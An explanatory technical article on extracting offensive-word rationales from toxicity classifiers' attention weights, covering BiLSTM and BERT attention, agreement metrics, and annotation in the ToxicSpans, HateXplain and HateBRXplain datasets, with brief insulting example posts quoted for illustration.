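# Attention weights as a guide to offensive words in toxicity classifiers, and their agreement with human rationales

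## Toxicity classifiers, attention and the measures of agreement

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates how likely people are to find a whole post, such as a comment under a news article, toxic, meaning rude, insulting, hateful or threatening. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, included the post "Youre an idiot." in the test data of a public competition on toxic language. A working classifier gives the whole post a single label, toxic. The competition's annotators marked characters 9 to 13, counting from zero, which are the word "idiot". The question is whether those same five characters can be recovered from the classifier, although it wasn't trained to identify individual words.

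Knowing which words led a classifier to flag a post matters little when the post is three words long. But comments can run to a thousand characters, and often the classifier only selects posts for a human moderator to check. Moderators prefer seeing which parts of a post raised its score to seeing the score alone, according to Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*. Highlighting lets a moderator go straight to the objectionable part, or see that it is harmless and overrule the classifier. There is less evidence on how much time this saves. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, noted that few published studies involved real moderators. They ran one and found that structured explanations made moderators faster, but this may not hold for plain highlights.

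One way to find the offensive words in a post is sequence labelling: people mark the toxic spans in thousands of posts, and a model trains on those marks to tag each word. The marking is slow and expensive, while large collections of posts labelled only as toxic or non-toxic already exist, so there is interest in methods that need only those labels. Many classifiers compute an attention weight for each word, a share between 0 and 1, while producing their output. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation*, pointed out that these weights highlight suspicious words without any highlighted words in the training data. Attention-based rationale extraction marks every word whose weight passes a threshold. The usefulness of the marks depends a good deal on what the weights are, which differs between two families of model.

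### Tokens

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. BERT, a pretrained model from Google that many researchers adapt into classifiers, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). It splits words outside that vocabulary into smaller pieces, called subwords. This is likely to happen to slang and deliberate misspellings, which are common in toxic posts.

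When a word is split into pieces, the weights on those pieces have to be combined to get one weight per word. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), where about 8% of words were split, adds them up, which keeps the total across all words at 1. Adding can also raise the weight of a word split into four pieces, because it gets the sum of four weights.

BERT also adds a classification token (CLS) to the start of every post and a separator token (SEP) to the end. Neither corresponds to anything in the original post, but both receive attention weight.

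### One set of weights in a recurrent classifier

A recurrent network goes through a post token by token and keeps a running vector, the state, which it updates at each step. A BiLSTM runs two such chains, one from each end, so that the state $h_i$ at position $i$ carries information about token $i$ and about the tokens on both sides of it. A simple recurrent classifier bases its decision on the last state alone. Pooling attention replaces that last state with a weighted sum of all $n$ states:

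$$h_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i h_i$$

To get the weights, a small feed-forward network turns each state $h_i$ into a single number $s_i$, and a softmax function rescales these numbers so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j)}$$

A final layer converts $h_{\text{sum}}$ into a probability that the post is toxic. Training adjusts the weighting network together with the rest of the model, using only the label of the whole post as the target, so nobody specifies which words should get weight. Pavlopoulos and colleagues built the 2017 version on a one-directional recurrent network, with four layers in the weighting network. The 2022 paper used the same kind of attention on a BiLSTM.

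Suppose, as a favourable example with invented numbers, that the weights for "Youre", "an", "idiot" and the full stop are 0.12, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.03. Any threshold between 0.12 and 0.80 then marks only "idiot". There is a real argument for using the weights this way. The last layer receives only the weighted sum of the states, so a state with a weight near zero can contribute almost nothing.

The weight $a_i$ multiplies the state $h_i$, not the word itself. The state at the full stop may carry plenty of information about "idiot", in which case a high weight on the full stop would in effect be a high weight on the insult. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, suggest that this mixing of information from different words is the likely reason why attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. One variant in the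 2017 paper avoids the problem by applying the weights directly to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word without its context, so each weight belongs to one word. However, the classifier then has no information about word order.

### 144 sets of weights in BERT

BERT is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each layer computes a new vector for every token as a weighted mixture of vectors from all the tokens in the text, without carrying a running state from one token to the next.

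To do so the layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, after scaling and a softmax, gives the weight of token $j$ in the new vector for token $i$. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

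where $d$ is the length of a key vector. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large (if the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance $d$), and large inputs push the softmax into a region where training barely moves. For a post of $n$ tokens, the softmax part is an $n \times n$ table in which each row adds up to 1.

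An attention head is one such computation. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned projections, and joins their results. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights. For a post of 25 tokens, these tables hold 90,000 weights, compared with 25 in the BiLSTM. "The attention weight on *idiot*" therefore refers to a single number in the BiLSTM, but it has no definite meaning in BERT until someone chooses a layer, a head or an average over heads, and a row of the table.

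The CLS row in the last layer is an obvious candidate because BERT's label comes from the final vector of the CLS token, and the weights in this row fed directly into that vector. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021) used this row in *HateXplain*, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with human marks. The 2022 toxic-spans paper averaged the last layer's heads.

Attention weights are an imperfect guide to which words matter, because a token can receive a large weight and still have little effect on the model's output. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base over 1,000 passages of Wikipedia and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. A few heads put more than half their weight on the previous token, whatever it was, and a few others did the same with the next token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all the weight went to the separator token. Clark and colleagues think heads default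 to the separator when their usual pattern does not apply. They found that changing the weight on it had little effect on BERT's output from about layer 5 upwards.

In the last layer of BERT, before any training on toxicity labels, the attention weights in the CLS row had an average entropy of 3.89 nats. Equal weights on about 49 tokens would give the same entropy, and the passages had at most 128 tokens. Training on toxicity labels may well sharpen the row, but such diffuse attention is a poor starting point for a method that needs a few words to stand out.

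BERT has the BiLSTM's mixing problem to a greater degree, because eleven layers have already blended the token vectors by the time the last layer computes its weights. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) calls top-layer attention a local technique because it covers the dynamics of only one layer. Some classifiers built on BERT also do not rely on CLS alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, describes work showing that the CLS vector discards useful information from other tokens and from intermediate layers, and a model that pools over those tokens and layers instead. The CLS row would miss part of the path from words to label in such a model.

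### Other ways to score words

Attention is one attribution method among several, an attribution method being any procedure that scores how important each input word was to an output. It costs next to nothing, because the weights exist as soon as the classifier has run. The main alternatives take additional computation:

- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the vector of each word.
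- LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the post, fits a simple model to the results, and takes that model's coefficients as the scores.
- SHAP divides the output among the words according to each word's average contribution when it joins different subsets of the others.
- Input erasure removes or masks a word, runs the classifier again, and takes the drop in its output as the word's score.

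All of these produce continuous scores, so each of them needs a threshold before it can mark words, just as attention does.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. When the explanation is a set of marked words, the usual test of plausibility is how closely they match a human rationale, the words an annotator marked as the reason for the label.

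An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and this matters a lot for toxicity classifiers. Mathew and colleagues point to a known fault in hate speech classifiers, which may label a harmless comment toxic merely because it mentions an often-attacked group, with words like "gay", "black" or "muslim". Suppose a classifier with this fault gives "My Muslim neighbour is an idiot" a toxicity score of 0.90 and "My Muslim neighbour is a dentist" a score of 0.85. Annotators mark "idiot" in the first post, so an explanation that highlights "idiot" is plausible, but it is unfaithful because replacing that word barely lowers the score. A moderator who sees this explanation would remove the post without learning that the classifier also scores harmless posts as toxic. An explanation that highlights "Muslim" would expose the fault, although it would look like a mistake.

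Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, which limits what human rationales can prove. If people knew what the model relied on, they would not need the explanation. Nor is better performance by users evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. By the same argument, explanations that speed up moderators are useful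 for moderation, but the speedup is not evidence that they are faithful.

They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation short of the full model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails.

### Measuring the match with human marks

If a system marks "an idiot" in the opening example, where the annotators marked only "idiot", its score depends on the measure more than one might expect.

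The toxic-spans papers use character F1. Let $S$ be the set of character positions the system marked and $G$ the set that people marked. Precision $P$ is the share of the system's characters that people marked too, recall $R$ is the share of people's characters that the system found, and F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

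"An idiot" covers eight characters with the space, and five of them are correct. That gives a precision of 0.625, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. A system's score is its average F1 over all test posts.

The formula does not work for toxic posts that contain no span people agreed on, perhaps because the toxicity lies in sarcasm. By convention, such a post scores 1 if the system marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one word. In the 2022 dataset, about 5,000 of some 11,000 posts have no agreed span, so a system that never marked a word would still average around 0.45.

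Token F1 is the same calculation with tokens instead of characters, so a long word counts no more than a short one. "An idiot" has one correct token out of two, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score falls to 0.67.

IoU F1 works on whole spans. The intersection over union (IoU) of two spans $A$ and $B$ is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens that either covers:

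$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match if its IoU with some human span is more than 0.5, and calculate F1 from the matches. If the prediction is "an idiot" and the human span is "idiot", the IoU is exactly 0.5, so the score is 0. The same prediction scores 0.77 on character-level F1. Most toxic spans in the competition's training data are single words, so such near misses are plausible, and scores on different measures are not comparable.

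All three measures need a threshold, and a poor one can make agreement look low even when the scores are good. Two other measures, AUPRC and AUC, avoid this problem because they depend only on how the scores rank the words. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold moves through all its possible values. AUC is the corresponding area for the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen human-marked token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half.

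Their baselines differ, which makes it easy to misread them. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 on any dataset. For AUPRC, random scores give roughly the share of tokens that people marked. In HateXplain annotators marked about 5.5 tokens per hateful or offensive post, and posts average 23.4 tokens, so chance is somewhere near 0.23. (Papers on toxicity also report AUC for a different task, the classifier's ability to separate toxic posts from harmless ones. A classifier can do very well on that and badly on the words.)

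### Measuring reliance

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two faithfulness measures in ERASER, do without human marks and test the explanation against the classifier itself. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on post $x$, and $r$ for the words that the explanation marks. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

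where $x \setminus r$ is the post with the marked words removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the marked words go, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words stay. There a low value is good, and a negative one means that the classifier is more confident with the marked words alone than with the full post.

In the example of the Muslim neighbour, if the classifier's score of 0.90 falls to 0.86 without "idiot" and to 0.20 without "Muslim", the explanation that picks "idiot" has a comprehensiveness of 0.04 and the one that picks "Muslim" has 0.70. Every plausibility measure would rank the "idiot" explanation higher.

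Continuous scores such as attention weights again need a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues take as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in the dataset, and Mathew and colleagues take the top five for the same reason, so the human marks do come in after all, but only through their length. To depend less on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also average over several, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn:

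$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \right)$$

Here $B$ is the set of cut-offs and $r_k$ the tokens removed at the $k$-th cut-off. They calculate sufficiency in the same way. The scheme suits long documents better than social media posts, since 1% of a 23-token post is less than one token.

Neither measure shows the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such methods, describes all current tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions, can disagree across tasks and models, and leave validation an open problem. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests that remove words assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. That looks doubtful for some posts, such as one in the competition's test set that begins "what a dummy, dummy has no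 regard for the law". If the first "dummy" is removed, the second is still there, so the classifier's output may hardly change. An explanation that marked only the first one would then get a comprehensiveness near zero, even if the classifier had relied on both.

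## How people marked offensive words, and how far they agree

Plausibility scores treat the human marks as the right answer, so errors and disagreements in the marks limit how high any method can score. The evidence on attention in toxicity classifiers comes mainly from three datasets with human marks: ToxicSpans and HateXplain, both in English, and HateBRXplain, in Portuguese. Their annotators followed different instructions and marked noticeably different things.

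### ToxicSpans

The posts in ToxicSpans come from Civil Comments, a start-up that ran a commenting system for publishers from 2015 to 2017. Crowd workers had already rated whole comments for toxicity. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) randomly selected 11,035 of the roughly 30,000 comments that at least half of the raters had found toxic, and paid a new group of crowd workers to mark the toxic parts. The 2021 competition had already used 10,629 of these posts.

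The annotators knew that a majority of earlier raters had judged each comment toxic. They highlighted the word sequences responsible and decided how long each highlight should be. The researchers also had them label each highlight with a type, such as insult or threat, mainly to keep them engaged, and merged the types afterwards. Annotators could tick one box if they thought a comment was not toxic, or another if the whole comment would need highlighting. If they ticked either box, they were supposed to highlight nothing.

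The researchers then combined the marks character by character, keeping a character only if more than half of the post's annotators had highlighted it. If three annotators mark "idiot", "an idiot" and "what an idiot", the agreed span is "an idiot". If one marks "idiot", another marks "clown" later in the post and the third ticks "not toxic", there is no agreed span.

It isn't entirely clear how many people marked each post. The 2022 paper gives three, while Pavlopoulos and colleagues reported between two and seven for the competition. The project paid for 59,486 judgements, or about 5.4 per post, so three looks too low as an average, even if some of them were quality checks. The number matters because one annotator who disagrees can block a mark when there are two annotators but not when there are seven.

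The spans annotators agreed on are short, and "stupid" and "idiot" are among the most frequent in the competition's training data. In the 2022 version, the average span is 7 characters long and the average post is 208. The spans cover less than 20% of the text in the vast majority of posts.

To measure agreement, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five people mark each of 87 posts. They treated every character as a separate decision, toxic or not, and calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators:

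$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of characters on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how much each of them marked. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance lowers agreement scores sharply when the marked spans are short. Suppose that in a post of 200 characters one person marks "idiot" and another marks "an idiot". They agree on 197 characters, or 98.5%, but they would agree on 93.7% by chance, so kappa is 0.76. If the second person decides that the post is not toxic and marks nothing, they agree on 97.5% of the characters, but kappa is 0.

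The average kappa was 0.48 on all 87 posts, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority of the five annotators found toxic, and 0.65 on the 31 that all five found toxic. So a good part of the disagreement is about whether a post is toxic at all. But annotators also disagree about which words make a post toxic, since kappa was well below 1 even on the posts that all five found toxic. Agreement in the competition was similar, at 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts and always above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000.

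### Why nearly half the posts have no agreed span

Besides its count of about 5,000 posts without an agreed span, the 2022 paper gives their share as 48.7%. The two figures are compatible, since 48.7% of the dataset is roughly 5,360 posts. However, the percentage may have been taken by mistake from another dataset in the same paper, where 1,354 of 2,778 posts, also 48.7%, do contain a toxic span. As a check, ToxicSpans averages 0.58 spans per post, so at most 58% of its posts can have a span and at least 42% must have none.

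All of these posts had counted as toxic in the first round of rating. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the missing spans: the majority rule discards marks that too few annotators share, and some toxicity is hard to pin on particular words. The sample of 87 posts suggests that the first reason explains most of the cases. In 36 of them (41%), fewer than three of the five annotators found the post toxic at all, so no character could have reached a majority. Because the sample is small, the true share could be ten points higher or lower.

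Some posts with no agreed span still contain offensive words. One example from the competition's test set is "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove". When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested their best sequence labeller on 1,001 posts, it marked text in 173 posts that had no agreed span. They counted these as errors by the labeller, but the examples they print contain words like "crap", "bullshit" and "stupid".

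Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not publish the share of empty posts in the competition's test set. The set averages 0.92 spans per post and some posts have two, so more than 8% must be empty. The training set averages 1.39 spans per post, so it could have hardly any empty posts.

The whole competition release averages about 1.3 spans per post, more than twice the 0.58 of the 2022 version, although the posts are largely the same. The two versions must differ in how they combine the marks, perhaps in whether people who marked nothing count towards the majority. Neither paper explains the gap, so scores on the two versions should not be compared directly.

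### HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They found the posts by searching for terms from existing lists of hateful and offensive words. Posts with an obviously offensive word are therefore more common in the dataset than in ordinary use, which should make the task easier for any method that highlights words.

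Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the researchers used the majority label. They set aside the 919 posts on which all three workers chose different labels. Agreement on the labels was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. Alpha measures agreement, like kappa, and can handle more than two annotators and missing answers.

Two or three people then highlighted the words that could justify the label, for hateful and offensive posts only. They were not always the people who had chosen the label, so someone who thought a post merely rude could have to justify "hate speech". They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, just under a quarter of the average post. In ToxicSpans, posts with any marks have about 8 marked characters, which is one or two short words, or 4% of the average length. The percentage is lower partly because ToxicSpans posts are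 longer, but 5.5 tokens is also several times as much text as 8 characters.

The instructions probably explain most of the rest. The ToxicSpans annotators were looking for toxic words and could tick a box if there were none. The HateXplain annotators were marking words to justify a label that had already been chosen. Hate speech also targets a group, so the justification has to include the group as well as the insult. The three most common content words in the hate speech rationales are two slurs and "moslems", and "white" is among the top three for offensive posts.

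*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to handle differences between annotators, gives an example from HateXplain. The post attacks people who favour illegal immigration and Islamic refugees as "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators called it hate speech and marked words such as "immigration", "islamic" and "progressives". The third called it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". Judging by the examples in ToxicSpans, "idiot" is the word its annotators would have been most likely to mark.

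If a classifier has the fault described earlier and treats the word "Muslim" as toxic wherever it appears, an explanation can expose the fault by highlighting that word. The highlight would look wrong when compared with the human annotations in ToxicSpans, but often right when compared with those in HateXplain.

A crude experiment in the 2022 paper shows how far apart the two standards are. Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed all the words that people had marked in HateXplain and used the list to find toxic words in ToxicSpans. It scored a character F1 of 10.6%, barely better than the 7.3% for random marking, while a list made from ToxicSpans' own training posts scored 41.0%. The HateXplain list did worse mainly because its precision was 7.1%, against 39.1% for the other list. Most of what it marked was not offensive enough for the ToxicSpans annotators. Pavlopoulos and colleagues think the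 gap arises because toxicity is a broader category than hate speech. If that were the main reason, the HateXplain list should have missed many toxic words, but its recall (43.7%) was nearly as good as that of the other list (48.7%).

### How the marks are merged

Researchers who use HateXplain also combine its marks in different ways. Mathew and colleagues average them, so that a word marked by two annotators out of three gets 2/3, and then rescale the averages into target weights for training. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, keep the words that at least half of the annotators marked. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, keep every word that anyone marked. The immigration post shows what difference this makes:

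| Rule | Words kept in the immigration post | If only two people marked a post |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | Nine, including "idiot" | One mark is enough |
| At least half | Six, without "idiot" | One mark is enough |
| More than half (the ToxicSpans rule) | Six, without "idiot" | Both must agree |
| Average | Nine: four at 1, two at 2/3, three at 1/3 | Weights of 1 or 1/2 |

Under the most inclusive rule, Herrewijnen and colleagues count an average of 11 marked tokens in 27. They count BERT's subwords, so these numbers don't exactly match the original paper's 5.5 and 23.4. With about two in five tokens counted as correct, even random highlighting would do fairly well on precision. A method's score on HateXplain can therefore change a lot with the choice of rule, even if the method stays the same.

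Estimates of how far the HateXplain annotators agree also vary. Mathew and colleagues found an average Jaccard overlap (the same measure as IoU) of 0.54 between pairs of annotators. Muscato and colleagues found a token-level IoU of 0.35, apparently for the same dataset. Their paper labels both of its results as HateBRXplain, apparently by misprint, but the order of the results makes it fairly clear that this one is for HateXplain.

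The chance level in the first calculation is also odd. Mathew and colleagues report an overlap of 0.36 for annotators who pick five tokens at random. For a post of 23 tokens, the expected overlap is only about 0.13. Short posts would raise the average, but it would take a great many of them to reach 0.36. The lower estimate of agreement may be safer. Muscato and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.49 for the rationales, slightly above the 0.42 for the labels.

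### HateBRXplain

*HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) added rationales to an existing collection of 7,000 Instagram comments in Brazilian Portuguese. The comments appeared under posts by Brazilian politicians in the second half of 2019, according to *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), which extends the same collection. Half of the comments are offensive, and only these have rationales. Two annotators marked each offensive comment.

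Muscato and colleagues report clearly higher agreement than HateXplain, with an alpha of 0.62 for the rationales and 0.75 for the labels, and a token-level IoU of 0.67. This may well be because their annotators were experts rather than crowd workers. However, the annotators also had an easier task, with two labels instead of three and comments that were all about one country's politics. Nobody seems to have had experts and crowd workers mark the same posts, which would show whether expertise explains the difference.

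### Toxicity without a toxic word

Some posts, including some sarcastic ones, are toxic even though none of their words is offensive by itself. One ToxicSpans post begins "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture". It is hostile to a group of people, but annotators did not agree on any toxic span in it.

Classifiers can still recognise many such posts. In the other dataset of 2,778 toxic posts, Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared the posts in which their sequence labeller found a toxic span with those in which it found none. A separate BERT classifier gave the first group an average toxicity score of 0.94 and the second 0.80. Such posts complicate attention-based rationale extraction. Attention weights add up to 1 in every post, so some word always has the largest weight, even where people would not mark anything.

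People also find it hard to judge highlights in posts like these. Muscato and colleagues showed five people the words that a model had picked out in 40 HateXplain posts and asked them to rate how plausible the highlights were, from 1 to 5. For a post that openly abused Muslims, four people gave a 4 and the other gave a 3. For a post joking that girls should join the Boy Scouts to bring the boys sandwiches "like real women", the ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The researchers chose these two posts to illustrate high and low agreement, so the examples don't show how often people disagree.

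### Mistakes in the marks

Teams in the 2021 competition examined their systems' errors and found that some were actually mistakes in the annotations. Pavlopoulos and colleagues sort these mistakes into toxic words that the annotators missed, harmless words that they marked, and repeated words that they marked in one place but not in another. For example, if a post contains "stupid" twice and the annotators marked only one, a system that marks both gets a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, even though most people would call its answer perfect.

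One team also found bias in how racial and ethnic terms were labelled. Despite the instructions about the tick-boxes, 34 posts in the 2022 version are marked from beginning to end. Fourteen of these contain only one word, so marking that word meant marking the whole post.

Other cases are more a matter of taste. In the test set, the agreed span in "Time to give the opposition weapons and overthrow this jerk" is "jerk", though many readers would find the call to arms worse. In a post that begins "you are a paid liberal hack of stupidity", the agreed span is "stupidity", without "hack". The majority rule seems to favour familiar insults, because everyone notices them and there is little doubt where they start and end. Nobody reported how often any of these cases occur, so the scores can't be corrected for them.

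### How high a score could go

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of what counts as a good score. For two sets of marked tokens, F1 follows directly from the IoU:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

If HateXplain annotators overlap by 0.35 on average, one annotator scored against another would get a token F1 of about 0.52. The more generous overlap figure of 0.54 would give 0.70, and HateBRXplain's 0.67 would give 0.80. These F1 scores are slight overestimates, because the formula for converting overlap to F1 doesn't carry over exactly to averages. A method that reaches 0.5 on HateXplain may thus be doing about as well as a person. A method can also agree with the merged marks of several annotators better than the annotators agree with each other, because merging removes some individual quirks.

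It is debatable how much of the disagreement is noise. Muscato and colleagues think much of it reflects real differences in how people read a post, although they accept that some comes from careless or unreliable annotators. The immigration post supports this view, because the annotator who marked "idiot" had also chosen a different label, and the marks fit that label. A majority vote discards this information. Pavlopoulos and colleagues worried that it would also silence minorities, so they released every annotator's marks alongside the merged ones.

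Adding annotators would not solve every problem with human rationales. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that these rationales may be incomplete, since other words in the text could justify the label equally well. An annotator who has to justify the label "offensive" for a post with three insults might mark only the first. If the classifier relied on the other two, an accurate explanation of its output would score zero for agreement with the annotator. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that words that are informative to a person may not be informative to a model, and vice versa.

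## Turning attention weights into marked words

Annotators either mark a word or don't, whereas attention gives every word in a post some weight. Comparing the two requires deciding how much weight counts as a mark. Several smaller decisions come before that one, and they can change the agreement score even if the classifier and its weights stay the same.

### The procedure

1. Train a toxicity classifier on posts that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic as a whole.
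2. Run the new post through the classifier, and keep both the toxicity score and the attention weights.
3. If the classifier judges the post non-toxic, return no marked words and stop. Pavlopoulos and colleagues put the dividing line at a score of 0.5 in their 2022 experiments.
4. In a transformer, choose the layer, the heads and the row of weights to use, for instance the average over the heads of BERT's last layer. A recurrent classifier with pooling attention doesn't need this step.
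5. Drop the weights on special tokens such as CLS and SEP.
6. Combine the weights of subwords into one weight per word.
7. Mark every word whose weight passes the cut-off.
8. Convert the marked words into character positions in the original post.

Step 3 is there because attention weights add up to 1 even in a polite post, so some words will often pass the cut-off and be marked. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, measured this problem for integrated gradients, which uses gradients instead of attention weights. Without a classifier to screen posts first, the method left only 20% of non-toxic Civil Comments posts and 7% of normal HateXplain posts unmarked. Adding a BERT classifier raised these figures to 95% and 81%.

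The classifier can also make the marking worse, because a toxic post it wrongly labels harmless gets no marked words. This is probably the main reason F1 on the toxic HateXplain posts fell from 0.540 to 0.467 when Schouten and colleagues added the classifier. F1 hardly changed on the competition's toxic posts.

Even though every post in the competition had been rated toxic, the right answer was quite often to mark nothing. In *UIT-ISE-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Luu and Nguyen (2021) found that 6.1% of training posts and 19.7% of test posts had no agreed span. A system scores 0 on such a post if it marks anything, so a system that marks at least one word in every test post can't score above 0.803. Luu and Nguyen used a ready-made toxicity classifier to cancel some of their sequence labeller's marks, and F1 rose from 0.613 to 0.622. For example, the labeller had marked "loser" in "Indeed,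 people the world over, all know that President Trump is a loser!", which had no agreed span, and the classifier cancelled the mark.

After the special tokens are dropped in step 5, the remaining weights no longer add up to 1, so it makes sense to rescale them. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.60 in one post and 0.10 in another. The words then share 0.40 in the first post and 0.90 in the second. Without rescaling, a cut-off that suits the second post will miss words in the first.

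The choice between adding and averaging in step 6 matters most for words that BERT splits. If an insult splits into two pieces with weights of 0.12 and 0.08, adding gives 0.20 and averaging gives 0.10. A cut-off of 0.15 therefore marks the word only if the weights are added. Averaging can miss an insult when most of the weight falls on one piece.

Errors in step 8, the conversion to character positions, can lower a system's score substantially. Rusert (2021), in *NLP UIOWA at Semeval-2021 Task 5*, examined 100 posts in which the team's best single system had missed toxic text, and found conversion errors in 75 of them. The system cleaned each post before classifying it, so positions in the cleaned text didn't always match positions in the original. In one post it correctly picked out "dumb", but the mark ended up too far to the right, on the first four letters of "things". That system marked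 only words that both attention and input erasure had selected, but attention on its own would need the same conversion. Part of a low score may therefore come from the conversion rather than from attention. Recording where each word starts and ends before cleaning the text should prevent most of these errors.

Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, report that 9.54% of the marked characters in the training set are spaces, because annotators often highlighted whole phrases. A system that marks words one at a time misses these spaces unless it fills the gaps between neighbouring marked words. Filling one-character gaps raised the F1 of their sequence labeller only slightly, from 0.6720 to 0.6735.

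### Choosing a cut-off

Take the post "You are a complete idiot and a liar", with these invented weights:

| You | are | a | complete | idiot | and | a | liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

People marked "idiot" and "liar", which have nine letters between them. A cut-off of 0.30 marks only "idiot". Counting only letters, precision is then 1, recall is 5/9 and F1 is 0.71. A cut-off of 0.15 marks only the two insults, so F1 is 1.00. A cut-off of 0.08 also marks "complete". Recall stays at 1, but only 9 of the 17 marked letters are correct, so F1 drops to 0.69.

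Now lengthen the post to "You are a complete idiot and a liar and everyone who reads this paper knows it". The insults are the same, but the eight new words need some weight too, and it has to come from the others. If the new words take a share $m$ of the total and the scores behind the old weights do not change, the softmax shrinks every old weight by the same factor:

$$a_i' = (1-m)\,a_i$$

If the new words take 30% of the attention weight, "idiot" falls to 0.385, "liar" to 0.147 and "complete" to 0.07. The cut-off of 0.15 now misses "liar", and F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.71, although "liar" is as offensive as before. In a real BiLSTM, the scores would also shift a little because the states depend on the surrounding words.

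The simplest rule is to use one cut-off for all posts, such as 0.15, but it ignores post length. It also limits how many words a system can mark. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than $1/t$ words can exceed a cut-off of $t$, so a cut-off of 0.15 allows at most six marked words, even in a long post with ten insults. However, a single cut-off can leave a post unmarked when the weight is spread thinly, which may be right for a post without an offensive word.

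Top-k marks the $k$ words with the highest attention weights in every post, regardless of the post's length or how many insults it contains, if any. With $k=2$, it would mark a second word in "Youre an idiot" even though "idiot" is the only insult. Marking a top percentage of words lets the number of marks grow with the post's length, which helps only if longer posts contain more insults.

Rusert marked every token whose weight was above the average for its post. The average of $n$ weights that add up to 1 is $1/n$, so this cut-off is inversely proportional to the post's length. It is 0.125 for the eight-word post and 0.0625 for the sixteen-word one. Rusert didn't need any marked posts to set it. But the rule marks at least one word in every post unless all the weights are equal.

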